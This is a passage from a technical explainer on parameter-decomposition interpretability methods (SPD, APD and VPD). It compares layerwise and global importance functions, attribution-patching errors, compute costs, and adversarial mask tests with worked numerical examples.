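| 1 if importance is above 0, otherwise 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
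| 1 if importance is above 0.1, otherwise 0 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to the importance values | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| 1 if importance is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows the percentage of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss. It trained for 100,000 steps, so 11.8% means it reached that loss after about 11,800 steps. The percentages fall quickly because late training reduces the loss only slightly. Leaving out the remainder matrices, for example, raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72 but lowers the percentage by almost 18 points.

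The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 looks less severe in terms of probability. The geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls by about a fifth. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure for compute recovered, which is 10%. It comes from replacing the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few units at a time. They caution that comparing the two figures assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

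Very small importance values seem to be mostly noise. Ignoring values up to 0.1 raises the cross-entropy by only 0.01. It also makes the subcomponents much easier to interpret, as measured by a test in which a language model sees several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Values between 0.1 and 0.5 matter more, since ignoring them too adds another 0.07 to the cross-entropy.

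### Is the global function responsible?

These results show that a global function can support a fairly sparse decomposition of a small language model, but they don't show that a layerwise function would have done worse, because VPD changed more than the importance function. It also introduced adversarial ablations, a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, random subsets of masked matrices, a falling exponent p and the repaired sigmoid. The target model was different too: VPD decomposed a language model, while SPD had been tested only on toy networks.

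Bushnaq and colleagues isolated one of these changes by training a decomposition without the adversarial loss but with otherwise the same configuration. Their other additional runs vary the random seed or the number of subcomponents, or add a loss on the internal activations. They list no run that replaces the global function with a layerwise one.

A fair test would change only the importance function's inputs and keep its size, the target model and the losses fixed. Size matters because a function with 540 million parameters might outperform a tiny one even if both received the same activations. The inputs could be the activations for one matrix or all 24, at one position or all positions. Training all four versions would show whether any improvement comes from other layers, other tokens or the combination.

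Researchers would also have to compare the versions at the same reconstruction loss or the same number of important subcomponents. In VPD, raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 shortens the explanation and increases the cross-entropy from 2.94 to 3.02, without changing the importance function. A second function that gave 150 important subcomponents and a loss of 3.02 might therefore be no better than the first with a higher cut-off.

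The main practical evidence for the global function is that its developers, after working with smaller designs, recommend the global transformer for decomposing other transformers. But they don't report how much it improved on those designs. They say they have investigated its depth less than some other settings. They typically give it between half and twice as many layers as the target model, and the function here has twice as many.

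The theoretical argument for global functions is stronger. Some layerwise functions receive identical inputs in cases that require different importance values, so they must get at least one of them wrong. A global function can often distinguish these cases. How much this matters depends on how common such cases are in real language models, which the missing comparison would measure.

### Proposed improvements

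Bushnaq and colleagues describe their function's architecture as relatively simple for a difficult task. They suspect that more sophisticated architectures would predict importance more accurately, but they don't propose a specific design. The compression from 27,648 numbers to 2,048 is one obvious candidate for improvement. For instance, a function could receive each subcomponent's exact inner activation along with a summary of the rest of the network, which would combine SPD's input with VPD's.

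They also suggest replacing the near-binary importance values with graded cut-offs. Suppose deleting subcomponent A changes the output by 1, deleting B changes it by 0.1 and deleting C changes it by 0.01. Training with a single penalty coefficient might give A and B high importance values and C a low one. A graded function would instead predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent enters the explanation. Someone who could tolerate an error of 0.5 would keep only A, and someone who needed an error below 0.005 would keep all three.

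The current function already offers some of this, because you can apply different cutoffs to its fractional values. But Bushnaq and colleagues note that they didn't really train it for that purpose, and the penalty pushes values towards 0 or 1.

Graded cut-offs would still be limited when subcomponents overlap. Suppose the output consists of six numbers, each capped at 1. Subcomponent A supplies the first three, B supplies the last three, and C supplies the middle four. The shortest exact explanation is A and B. If we accept two wrong numbers, C alone is enough, whereas A or B alone would get three wrong. C therefore belongs in the rough explanation but not in the exact one. A single cut-off per subcomponent can't represent this, because a subcomponent that appears in a rough explanation must also appear in every more detailed one.

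### Grouping subcomponents by shared importance

To reassemble mechanisms that span several matrices, Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same positions. They count a subcomponent as important if its importance value is above 0.01, and a group as important if any of its members is.

Their algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs to shorten the total description, which has a length of

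sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + αr)

Here, s is the number of positions where the group is important, k is the number of groups, and r is the number of subcomponents in the group. The first term measures how much information it takes to say which group is important, and the second measures how much it takes to describe the group's contents. The researcher chooses α.

Take 1,024 groups, so that log₂ k is 10, and set α to 1. Two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions. Kept apart, they cost 200 × 11 = 2,200. If they share 90 of those positions, the merged group is important at 110 positions and costs 110 × 12 = 1,320, so merging pays off. If they share only 10, the merged group costs 190 × 12 = 2,280, and they should stay apart. (Merging also reduces k by one, which hardly matters here.)

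The choice of importance function can change the groups, so the same two subcomponents can look like one mechanism or two. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, two redundant subcomponents, A and B, were both active on 80 inputs and each was active alone on 10. SPD's functions rate each as important on 90 inputs, 80 of them shared. The objective that the algorithm minimizes is 180 × 11 = 1,980 for separate groups and 1,200 for a merged group, so the algorithm merges them. A global function can rate A as important on 90 inputs and B only on the 10 where A is inactive. A and B are then never important together, and the objective for separate groups falls to 1,100, so the algorithm leaves them apart.

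The method also compares importance only at the same token position, even though the function that predicts importance takes every position as input. In the induction circuit that Christensen and Smith decomposed, the second layer's query subcomponent matters at the final token and its key subcomponent at an earlier one. The two work together every time, but grouping by importance at the same position would never connect them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they did not tune α carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analysis because most subcomponents made sense individually.

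### Testing the groups

Shared importance is one way to group subcomponents. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared it with several alternatives while keeping the decompositions fixed. The main alternative was Fisher similarity, which groups subcomponents by how they affect the output, and Mayner had predicted that it would do best.

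The first test used 20 decompositions, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, of toy networks whose mechanisms are known. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a chance-level grouping scores 0.

| What the grouping uses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shared importance, exact values | 0.992 |
| Shared importance, cut-off at 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Shared importance, cut-off at 0.01 | 0.761 |
| K-FAC (gradients and activations) | 0.248 |
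| Fisher similarity | −0.012 |

Shared importance performed best by a wide margin, contrary to Mayner's prediction. Of its three versions, the one with a cut-off of 0.01, VPD's default, performed worst, but the difference from the exact values is uncertain because it varied so much between networks.

However, this was an easy test for shared importance. In these networks, a feature's subcomponents in different layers all matter whenever the feature is present, so the correct group is almost by definition the set of subcomponents that are important together. Mayner also gave every method the true number of groups, which no one knows for a language model. The SPD decompositions scored between 0.999 and 1, so layerwise importance functions were good enough to find groups that span layers in these networks.

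On a second set of 27 artificial decompositions with known groups, shared importance scored about 0 and Fisher similarity scored 0.36. Mayner had set a minimum standard that shared importance had to meet before a comparison counted, which prevents Fisher similarity from getting credit for beating a broken method. Shared importance didn't meet that standard here, so the comparison doesn't count. But the failure still shows that importance values sometimes carry no information about which subcomponents belong together.

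Mayner then turned to the four-layer language model, where the correct groups are unknown. The original plan required test texts from different documents, but the stored data doesn't record which document each sequence came from, so Mayner committed to a revised plan before computing any test results. Under this plan, Mayner tested which groups let researchers mask much of the model with the least change to its predictions. Groups based on shared importance did better than those based on K-FAC or another gradient-based measure, with little statistical uncertainty.

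The groups also differed in how well they captured particular behaviours, such as closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", Mayner measured how well the selected groups alone could restore the prediction "her". Groups based on shared importance restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability, while the other two kinds restored almost none. But deleting the shared-importance groups also disrupted predictions on unrelated text much more than deleting the others, as we would expect if they contained more of the machinery that the model uses for every prediction. Some of their advantage may therefore come from being less specific.

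Shared importance also had an advantage in the main test on the language model. VPD trains importance values to predict which subcomponents can be masked without changing the output, and the test measured how much masking changes the output. The result supports using these groups to describe the model more briefly, but it is weaker evidence that each group is a real mechanism.

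## What do layerwise and global measures cost?

The most direct way to measure importance is to ablate one part at a time, which takes one forward pass per part for each input. Testing each of VPD's 38,912 subcomponents on a single text therefore takes 38,912 passes, and testing each one separately at each of 512 token positions takes about 20 million.

Combinations soon become impossible to test. The table assumes a computer that runs 1,000 passes per second, and ablations that cover the whole text:

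| What we ablate | Forward passes for one text | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Each subcomponent alone | 38,912 | 39 seconds |
| Every pair | 757 million | 9 days |
| Every group of three | 9.8 trillion | 311 years |

Ablating subcomponents one at a time misses the redundancy in the earlier pair. Ablating them in pairs would reveal it, but would miss the redundancy among three subcomponents that can all replace one another. Researchers therefore have to estimate importance, and gradient-based estimates take the least compute.

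### Estimating ablations from gradients

Activation patching is a common form of direct measurement. Researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name. Then they run the first prompt again, but give one part of the network the activation it had on the second prompt, and record the change in a chosen number M, such as the logit of the correct next token. The number of runs grows with the number of parts times the number of prompts, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out.

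Attribution patching estimates the same change without running the patched network:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a and a′ are the part's activations on the first and second prompts. The derivative ∂M/∂a measures how fast M changes when a changes slightly, and the formula treats this rate as constant from a to a′. If the activation goes from 2 to 5 and the derivative is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3.

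Two forward passes, one per prompt, give a and a′ for every part of the network, and one backward pass from M gives all the derivatives. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every part, however many parts there are.

The same idea works for deleting a subcomponent. If h is its inner activation and y is the output of its matrix, deletion changes y by −hU, so the estimated effect on M is −h(U · ∂M/∂y). Deletion needs no second prompt, so one forward and one backward pass give estimates for all 38,912 subcomponents at every position.

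Mozer and Smolensky used gradients in 1988 to decide which parts of a network to trim. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to the connections between a language model's parts. An earlier method, ACDC, needed another forward pass for each connection it tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) focused on the largest models, which can have billions of parts to test on every pair of prompts.

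### Where the gradient misleads

The estimate fails when the derivative changes a lot between a and a′. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and s is the first token's score minus the second's. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At s = 10 this weight is 0.99995 and the softmax is saturated, meaning that small changes in s hardly affect the weight.

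If a patch lowers s from 10 to 0, the weight falls to 0.5. But the derivative at s = 10 is only 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.00045, about 1,100 times too small. It overestimates the effect of the reverse patch. The derivative at s = 0 is 0.25, so it predicts that raising s to 10 increases the weight by 2.5, although an attention weight can't exceed 1.

Braun and colleagues mention saturation as a weakness of gradient estimates and suggest integrated gradients as a possible remedy. This method averages the derivative at several points between the two activations. With five points, at s = 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, the predicted fall is 0.499, very close to the true value. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

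*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a cheaper correction. It splits the error into a quadratic term, which one extra gradient-like calculation can supply, and a remainder that is usually smaller. The next table applies this correction to the attention weight:

| Change in s | True change in weight | Gradient estimate | With the quadratic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | −0.231 | −0.197 | −0.242 |
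| From 10 to 0 | −0.500 | −0.00045 | −0.0027 |
| From 0 to 10 | +0.500 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The correction removes about two thirds of the error for the small patch but almost none for the large ones. When the softmax is saturated, its curvature at the starting point is tiny too, so the curvature doesn't reflect the large change further along.

Researchers could instead measure a few components exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the gradient estimate's error on test prompts. Components with large errors on one set of prompts also tended to have large errors on another, so a few exact measurements could show which components the gradient estimates poorly.

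The accuracy of the gradient shortcut also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For most kinds of change to the instruction, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. For changes to direction words, the gradient estimate was the largest positive one, but the measured effect was negative.

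Even perfect estimates of single ablations wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of ablating several subcomponents together. Both members of the redundant pair have a derivative of 0 in the intact network, so their estimated effects are 0. Their sum is also 0, although deleting both subcomponents changes the output.

### What APD paid for its attributions

APD used gradients to choose which components to train on each input. Braun and colleagues ran one backward pass for each number in the network's output and used the results to score the components. They couldn't use the gradient of the reconstruction loss, because that loss is at its minimum of 0 in the intact network, where every derivative is 0.

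A toy network with 100 outputs needs 100 backward passes. The four-layer language model has 50,277 possible next tokens, so it would need 50,277 passes for a single prediction. Braun and colleagues suggest that random combinations of the outputs might reduce the number to one, but they didn't test this.

APD then kept a fixed number of components per batch. With 100 inputs and an average of two components each, it would keep the batch's 200 highest scores, so one input could use five components and another none. A second forward pass used only the selected components, and a second backward pass trained them to reproduce the original output.

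A wrong attribution therefore trained the wrong components as well as distorting a measurement. The SPD paper (Bushnaq et al.) also points out that the components left out received no training signal from that step, which made mistakes harder to correct. APD's results were very sensitive to the number of active components, and the right number is usually unknown in advance.

APD also used a lot of memory, because each component was as large as the whole network. The 24 matrices in the four-layer model contain about 28.3 million weights, so 10,000 components would require storing 283 billion numbers. Braun and colleagues say that in the worst case, memory would grow with the square of the network's size.

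A rank-one subcomponent is stored as two vectors, which for a query matrix in the four-layer model contain 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers. All 38,912 subcomponents take 121 million numbers, about four times as many as the original matrices. Braun and colleagues had also considered decomposing a network one layer at a time to save memory. SPD and VPD avoid most of that memory use while still training against the output of the whole network.

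### Tracing credit in one forward pass

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) proposes Unpack, a method that uses neither gradients nor ablations. Unpack relies on the residual stream being a sum of the vectors that earlier components wrote. Each vector contributes to the predicted token's logit, and Unpack passes credit for that contribution back to the components that caused it.

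Suppose a neuron has a credit of 0.6 and an input of 3, of which one attention head supplied 2 and another supplied 1. The first head then gets a credit of 0.4 and the second gets 0.2. The method traces each head's credit back through its queries, keys and values until all the credit reaches the input tokens. The measure is global because credit can pass through any number of layers.

Chen and colleagues tested Unpack on the name-copying task. In GPT-2 Small, the best version gave the most credit to the correct name on 97 of 100 prompts, but on only 21 when it followed the keys alone. Unpack also recovered three known connections between groups of heads, each in at least 95% of the tracings.

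The number of scores grows with the number of heads per layer, the length of the text, and the square of the number of layers. For text of the same length, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 32 layers of 32 heads, requires about 19 times as many scores as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads. The number of paths grows much faster, so Unpack drops credits below 0.0001 and stores only the 2,000 strongest paths. As a result, it can miss weak paths in deep models.

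Chen and colleagues stress that Unpack describes what the model computed, not what it would compute after a change. Two heads that contribute equally to a neuron get equal credit, whether or not one alone would be enough to activate the neuron. Unpack takes little compute partly because it doesn't measure causal importance.

### Passes per training step

SPD and VPD do run ablated networks, but only a few per training step. The table counts forward passes for a model with 24 decomposed matrices, drawing random masks once for each loss:

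| Forward pass through the target model | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | 1 |
| Joint loss | 1 | – |
| Layerwise loss | 24 | – |
| Subset loss | – | 1 |
| Adversarial loss | – | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 5 |

Every forward pass except the first also needs a backward pass. Two of VPD's adversarial passes only improve the adversary's masks. The third updates the masks again and also trains the decomposition. The importance function runs once per step because all the ablations can use the same importance values.

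For a model with 480 matrices, SPD would need 482 forward passes, while VPD would still need only five. But Bushnaq and colleagues warn that deeper models may need more adversarial steps. Evaluation also takes more compute than training, because the team starts from new masks for each batch. The team's published tests use at least 20 steps, each with a forward and backward pass.

With VPD's subcomponents in all 24 matrices of the four-layer model, SPD's layerwise loss would take 24 times as many passes as its joint loss but only about 11 times as many multiplications. Each layerwise pass masks only one matrix, and a masked matrix takes more computation than an intact one. Masks differ by token, so a program can't build one masked matrix for the whole text and has to apply the subcomponents individually. If we count one multiplication per weight and ignore the attention between tokens, the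 original model takes about 67 million multiplications per token. The joint loss would take about 160 million. The layerwise loss would take about 71 million for each of its 24 passes, or 1.7 billion in total.

The adversary also takes up memory. VPD keeps a separate adversarial value for every subcomponent at every position in a batch, so a batch of 64 texts of 512 tokens each requires 1.28 billion values. The optimiser, Adam, stores two running averages for each value, which brings the total to 3.8 billion numbers. By comparison, the subcomponents, the importance function and their running averages take up about 2 billion.

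### How large are the importance functions?

Most of the parameters in VPD's importance function are in its eight transformer layers. We can count them from the published dimensions:

| Part of the function | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input compression | 27,648 × 2,048 | 56.6 million |
| Attention | 8 × 4 × 2,048 × 2,048 | 134.2 million |
| MLPs | 8 × 2 × 2,048 × 8,192 | 268.5 million |
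| Output | 2,048 × 38,912 | 79.7 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

The figures include biases, which add very little. The total is 19 times the number of weights that VPD decomposes.

A layerwise function can be far smaller or considerably larger. The alternatives below all rate the same 38,912 subcomponents:

| Importance function | Hidden neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A separate MLP per subcomponent, reading its inner activation | 16 | 1.9 million |
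| The same | 128 | 15 million |
| One shared MLP per matrix, reading the whole input vector | 2,048 | 136 million |
| A separate MLP per subcomponent, reading the whole input vector | 16 | 1.0 billion |
| The same | 64 | 4.0 billion |
| A separate MLP per subcomponent, reading all inner activations | 16 | 24 billion |

The first two sizes come from the SPD experiments, and Christensen and Smith used 64 hidden neurons for GPT-2 Small. The shared MLP's 2,048 hidden neurons match the width of VPD's function.

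Sharing a function reduces the number of parameters more than restricting its input does. Separate MLPs that each take one matrix's input would have two to seven times as many parameters as VPD's global transformer. In the last row, every subcomponent's function has an input for every other subcomponent, so doubling the number of subcomponents roughly quadruples the parameters. Separate functions of that kind would hardly be practical with this many subcomponents.

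For each token, VPD's importance function needs about 539 million multiplications, and the four masked passes of a training step need up to 750 million, including the remainder matrices. Making the importance function smaller would therefore shorten training, but by less than half even if the function needed no computation.

VPD's training run covered 13.1 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52.4 billion used to train the target model, but each token took far more computation. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, decomposing the model took between four and five times as much as training it.

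Once the importance function is trained, one pass through the target model and one through the function give every importance value for a text, using about as much compute as nine ordinary passes. Training takes about as much compute as ablating every subcomponent separately at every position of 70 texts. A program that skipped the layers and tokens an ablation can't affect might get through a few hundred texts with the same compute, but it would still test only one ablation at a time.

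### The speed of reading other tokens

Christensen and Smith measured how different inputs to the importance function affect training speed on their small induction model. The table shows training steps per second:

| What the function reads | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 10,240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One inner activation | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| The whole vector | 13 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
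| All tokens, ordinary attention | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| All tokens, FlexAttention | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

FlexAttention is software that runs custom forms of attention efficiently. At 1,024 tokens, reading all the tokens instead of one number made training about a third slower with FlexAttention and more than four times slower without it. The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because Christensen and Smith ran out of memory and reduced the batch from 64 texts to 4.

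Reading the whole vector appears to take no extra resources, but the vectors in this model contain only 16 numbers. In the four-layer VPD model they contain 768 or 3,072, and separate functions that read them would be hundreds of times larger than those that read one number. The results for attention are more informative, since the number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length in any model. VPD's function uses attention in all eight of its layers, although its texts have only 512 tokens.

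### Which cost would limit larger models?

A transformer with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, similar in size to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, has about 6.4 billion weights to decompose. If we keep VPD's proportions, the decomposition needs 1.7 million subcomponents, which contain 28 billion numbers in total.

The layerwise loss would need 192 passes per step. Its total compute grows with the square of the depth, because both the number of passes and the length of each pass grow with depth. The subset loss avoids this problem.

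The adversary's masks would take 54 billion numbers for the same batch of 32,768 tokens, or 163 billion with Adam's running averages. Researchers could reduce this by using smaller batches or starting with fewer subcomponents, since halving the number of subcomponents hardly changed the four-layer result. But fewer subcomponents would barely shrink the global importance function, because only its output matrix depends on their number. In the four-layer model, halving them would remove 40 million of the function's 539 million parameters.

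The importance function is harder to scale. Its size in the larger model depends on its design:

| Importance function for the 32-layer model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Separate MLPs reading one inner activation, 16 hidden neurons | 81 million |
| One shared MLP per matrix | 31 billion |
| Global transformer, half as deep as the target | 54 billion |
| Global transformer, twice as deep as the target | 123 billion |
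| Separate MLPs reading one input vector, 16 hidden neurons | 229 billion |

The shared MLPs and the global transformers are about 2.7 times as wide as the target model's residual stream, as in VPD. The two depths are the shallowest and deepest that VPD usually uses. A global function of this kind would have 8 to 19 times as many parameters as the weights it helps decompose.

These figures may still be too low for the global functions. In the four-layer model, VPD's function compresses its input by about 14 to 1. With 32 layers and the same proportions, it would have to compress about 1.2 million numbers to 11,000, or 108 to 1. Keeping the ratio at 14 to 1 would require a function eight times as wide, with about 6 trillion parameters.

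The input to a layerwise function comes from one matrix, so its size doesn't depend on the network's depth. As a network gets deeper, a global function must either compress its input more severely or grow much faster than the target model. No one has yet reported how much the input can be compressed before the importance values become less accurate.

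## Can an importance function give a false account of the network?

VPD's importance function takes activations from the whole network as input, so it could in principle identify individual texts and select a different set of subcomponents for each. If training had fitted the subcomponents to this selection, each set would produce the right output without showing how the network produces it.

A function that reads a single inner activation is less able to give a false account, because it can single out a text only if one read vector responds to that text and to little else. A global function can use anything in the activations. An average token position needs 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents in use, and a global function could choose that many in more than 10^400 ways.

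### The lookup table

The lookup table mentioned earlier is the extreme case. Bushnaq and colleagues describe it for a network with any number of training inputs, but two weights are enough to show how it works. Suppose a network adds two numbers, so its weight matrix is (1, 1), and that it has three training inputs. We can invent four components and work out what each contributes to the output:

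| Component | Weights | Input (1, 2) | Input (2, 1) | Input (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | (0, 3) | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Filler | (−4, −2) | −8 | −10 | −12 |
| Sum | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The first component alone gives the right output for the first input, the second for the second and the third for the third. The filler makes the four components sum to the network's weights, so the penalty on VPD's remainder matrix would be 0.

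Suppose each of the first three components has an importance of 1 on its own input and 0 on the others, and the filler has an importance of 0 everywhere. If we remove the unimportant components on each input, the output is right on all three. But on a new input such as (3, 1), where the network returns 4, the three components give 9, 3 and 6.

The penalties on importance don't rule the table out. The obvious accurate decomposition has one component, (1, 1), which is important on all three inputs. The table also has one important component per input, so the importance-minimality loss is the same for both. VPD's penalty on frequent importance is actually lower for the table. The penalty for a component that is fully important on s inputs is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s), which comes to 6 for the accurate decomposition's single component and 3 for the whole table.

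The table fails once we require that unimportant components can be removed in any combination. On the input (1, 2), keeping the first and second components gives an output of 9 instead of 3, and keeping the first component and the filler gives −5. Every component contributes something on every input, so all four would need an importance of 1 on all three inputs. The importance penalty would then be 12, compared with 3 for the honest decomposition.

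There is a realistic risk that VPD contains a partial lookup table, with narrow pieces that each suit a few kinds of text in place of general mechanisms. It can't contain a full one, because its 38,912 subcomponents are far too few to give each of the 13.1 billion tokens in its training run an entry. A full table would also fail on the separate texts that the team used for evaluation.

### Why random masks are a weak test

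Random masks would reveal the problem with the small table above, because on the input (1, 2) they would typically move the output about 3 away from its correct value. But errors from many small parts tend to average out.

Suppose 1,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0 on some input, and 500 of them add 0.01 to an output while the other 500 subtract 0.01. Together they contribute nothing. With random masks, their sum is typically about 0.09 away from 0. If we keep all the positive ones and delete all the negative ones, the sum is 5. Random masks would practically never come near that combination, however long training ran.

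Random masks could still be enough if the reconstruction loss averaged exactly 0 over all permitted masks, because it would then have to be 0 for each of them. But training always leaves some error. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, they could find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

### Finding the worst masks

VPD's adversary can't choose the masks freely, because each mask still has to satisfy m = g + (1 − g)r. It therefore adjusts r by gradient ascent on the reconstruction loss:

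```
L(r)     =  average over texts x of  D( f(x | W), f(x | W′(r)) )
∂L/∂r    =  (1 − g) · ∂L/∂m
new r    =  r + η · ∂L/∂r,  limited to the range 0 to 1
```

W stands for all the original matrices, W′(r) stands for the masked ones, and η is the step size. If a subcomponent is fully important (g = 1), the gradient with respect to its r is 0, so the adversary can't affect it.

Suppose the network needs a subcomponent at full strength, so that the output error is (1 − m)² for a mask m, but the importance function wrongly gives it g = 0.2. Starting from r = 0.5, the mask is 0.6 and the error is 0.16. The gradient of the error with respect to r is −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64. A gradient ascent step with step size 0.5 lowers r to 0.18 and the mask to 0.34, which raises the error to 0.43. The next step lowers r to 0, where the error is 0.64. Training the decomposition on these harmful masks pushes g up much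 harder than training on an average mask would.

Gradient ascent can get stuck. In the earlier example of ten subcomponents that could each produce the output alone, the output stays at 1 unless the ten masks sum to less than 1. A random start almost always lands where the output is constant and the gradient is 0, so the adversarial search would probably miss the problem too. Real networks are rarely this flat, but the example shows that passing an adversarial test doesn't prove that an importance function's account is true. Bushnaq and colleagues call their procedure relatively primitive and suggest directing it at more promising combinations, such as the subcomponents that are important on other texts in the same batch. In the lookup table, that would mean adding the second component to the first, which would expose the fault immediately.

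VPD uses two versions of the adversary. The evaluation version starts from fresh values and uses one r for each subcomponent across the whole batch. Sharing r makes the adversary find combinations that do damage on many texts at once. The masks can still differ between tokens, because g differs.

Training uses a version that needs less compute, in which the separate values of r for each position carry over to the next batch instead of being reset. Each training step includes three updates with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam typically moves a value by about the learning rate per update, so taking r from 0.5 to 0 needs around 17 training steps. Each step has a different text in that position, so the values can't adapt much to any single text.

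Bushnaq and colleagues describe this shortcut as efficient but not principled. The decomposition could learn to trap the adversary's values where they do no harm, which would lower the training loss without making the decomposition more accurate. They therefore start the adversary's values afresh for evaluation.

### What adversarial training changed

The direct evidence that the adversary helps comes from one comparison, between the main decomposition and the control run without an adversarial loss. Bushnaq and colleagues report that adversarial training greatly improved the decomposition at small values of r, where the masks remove most of each unimportant subcomponent. They show the improvement in a chart but don't state its size in the text.

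The improvement at that end of the range makes sense. If we draw 38,912 values of r at random, their average will almost certainly lie between 0.49 and 0.51. Training with random masks therefore hardly ever tests what happens when nearly all the unimportant subcomponents are removed at once, even though explaining an output by the important subcomponents alone means removing all the others.

Bushnaq and colleagues then tested the finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens, using increasing numbers of adversarial steps. The last column below converts the KL divergence into the fraction that remains, on a geometric average, of the probability the original model gave to its own predictions. The first row, for comparison, comes from a separate evaluation with random masks.

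| Masks | KL divergence | Probability remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 | 79% |
| 20 adversarial steps | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 steps | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 steps | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 steps | 25.3 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 320 steps | 40.2 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

A model that ignored the text and gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. So at 160 steps the masked model does far worse than uniform guessing, and it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. The team had altered only what the importance function rated as wholly or partly removable.

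The result is less alarming at 20 steps. Text generated under such masks wasn't complete nonsense, and the divergence of 0.83 isn't far above the 0.57 that VPD reached against its own adversary in training. But the decomposition clearly doesn't meet the strict definition of causal importance, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they expect that much greater robustness is achievable.

I would therefore read an importance of 0 as good evidence that the output survives when we weaken the subcomponent along with a random selection of others, but not as a guarantee that it survives every combination. We also can't tell from the table whether the collapse comes from a few badly underrated subcomponents or from thousands of tiny effects. If it is the latter, the test itself may be too strict.

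### Is full robustness too strict?

The example with 1,000 subcomponents could describe a network that works correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues consider networks in superposition that contain more circuits than neurons but use only a few circuits on any input. Each unused circuit adds a little interference, but these contributions are unrelated, so they mostly cancel and the network still works.

Suppose the circuit in use contributes 1 to the output, while 500 unused circuits contribute 0.01 each and another 500 contribute −0.01 each. We would like to explain the output by the one circuit in use. But an unrestricted adversary can delete the 500 negative contributions and raise the output from 1 to 6. To keep the change below 0.5, each negative circuit would need an importance of at least 0.9. The positive circuits would need the same importance, because the adversary could delete them instead.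 The explanation would then include 1,001 circuits instead of one, even though each unused circuit's contribution is only 1% the size of the used circuit's.

Using the same r for a whole batch removes much of this problem. If each unused circuit's contribution is randomly positive on some texts and negative on others, no choice of r works well on every text. An adversary choosing one r for 128 texts could raise the output by only about 0.35 on average, instead of 5. But if a defect changes the output in the same direction on every text, sharing r doesn't weaken the adversary at all.

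This makes the collapse at 160 steps harder to attribute to noise, because the adversary had to damage 65,536 token positions with about 39,000 values of r. But that many values still give it a lot of freedom. A useful check would be to find harmful masks on one batch and apply them to another. If they also did damage there, that would suggest a systematic fault.

There is good evidence that this kind of interference occurs in real networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model as 331 million "virtual weights", which are direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. Many of these connections exist only because everything must pass through a 256-dimensional residual stream.

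In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict a final "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output instead promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection does little harm because other parts of the model counteract it. Its measured effect on the predictions is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective connections from the same token.

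The researchers estimated every connection's effect on the output distribution and then removed the weakest connections. Removing the weakest 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of the KL divergences above), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. This supports the view that an explanation can leave out a lot of interference. However, they tested only one fixed selection, like deleting all the unimportant subcomponents together. They didn't search for the most harmful selection, which is what the objection is about.

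It also found no clean boundary between connections that matter and connections that don't. Their effects vary continuously across ten orders of magnitude, and some harmful connections have larger effects than many helpful ones. So we can't first remove the interference and then demand full robustness from what remains, and someone has to choose how small an effect must be to count as negligible.

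### The practical reply

Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't have a fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They propose judging it by the ablations people would want to perform. Suppose we want to erase a model's knowledge of biology, so we mask the subcomponents that are important on biological texts. The model should behave as before on other texts. The subcomponents we mask are very unlikely to match the random noise on some unrelated input, and if they did, the edited model would misbehave on that input and almost nowhere else.

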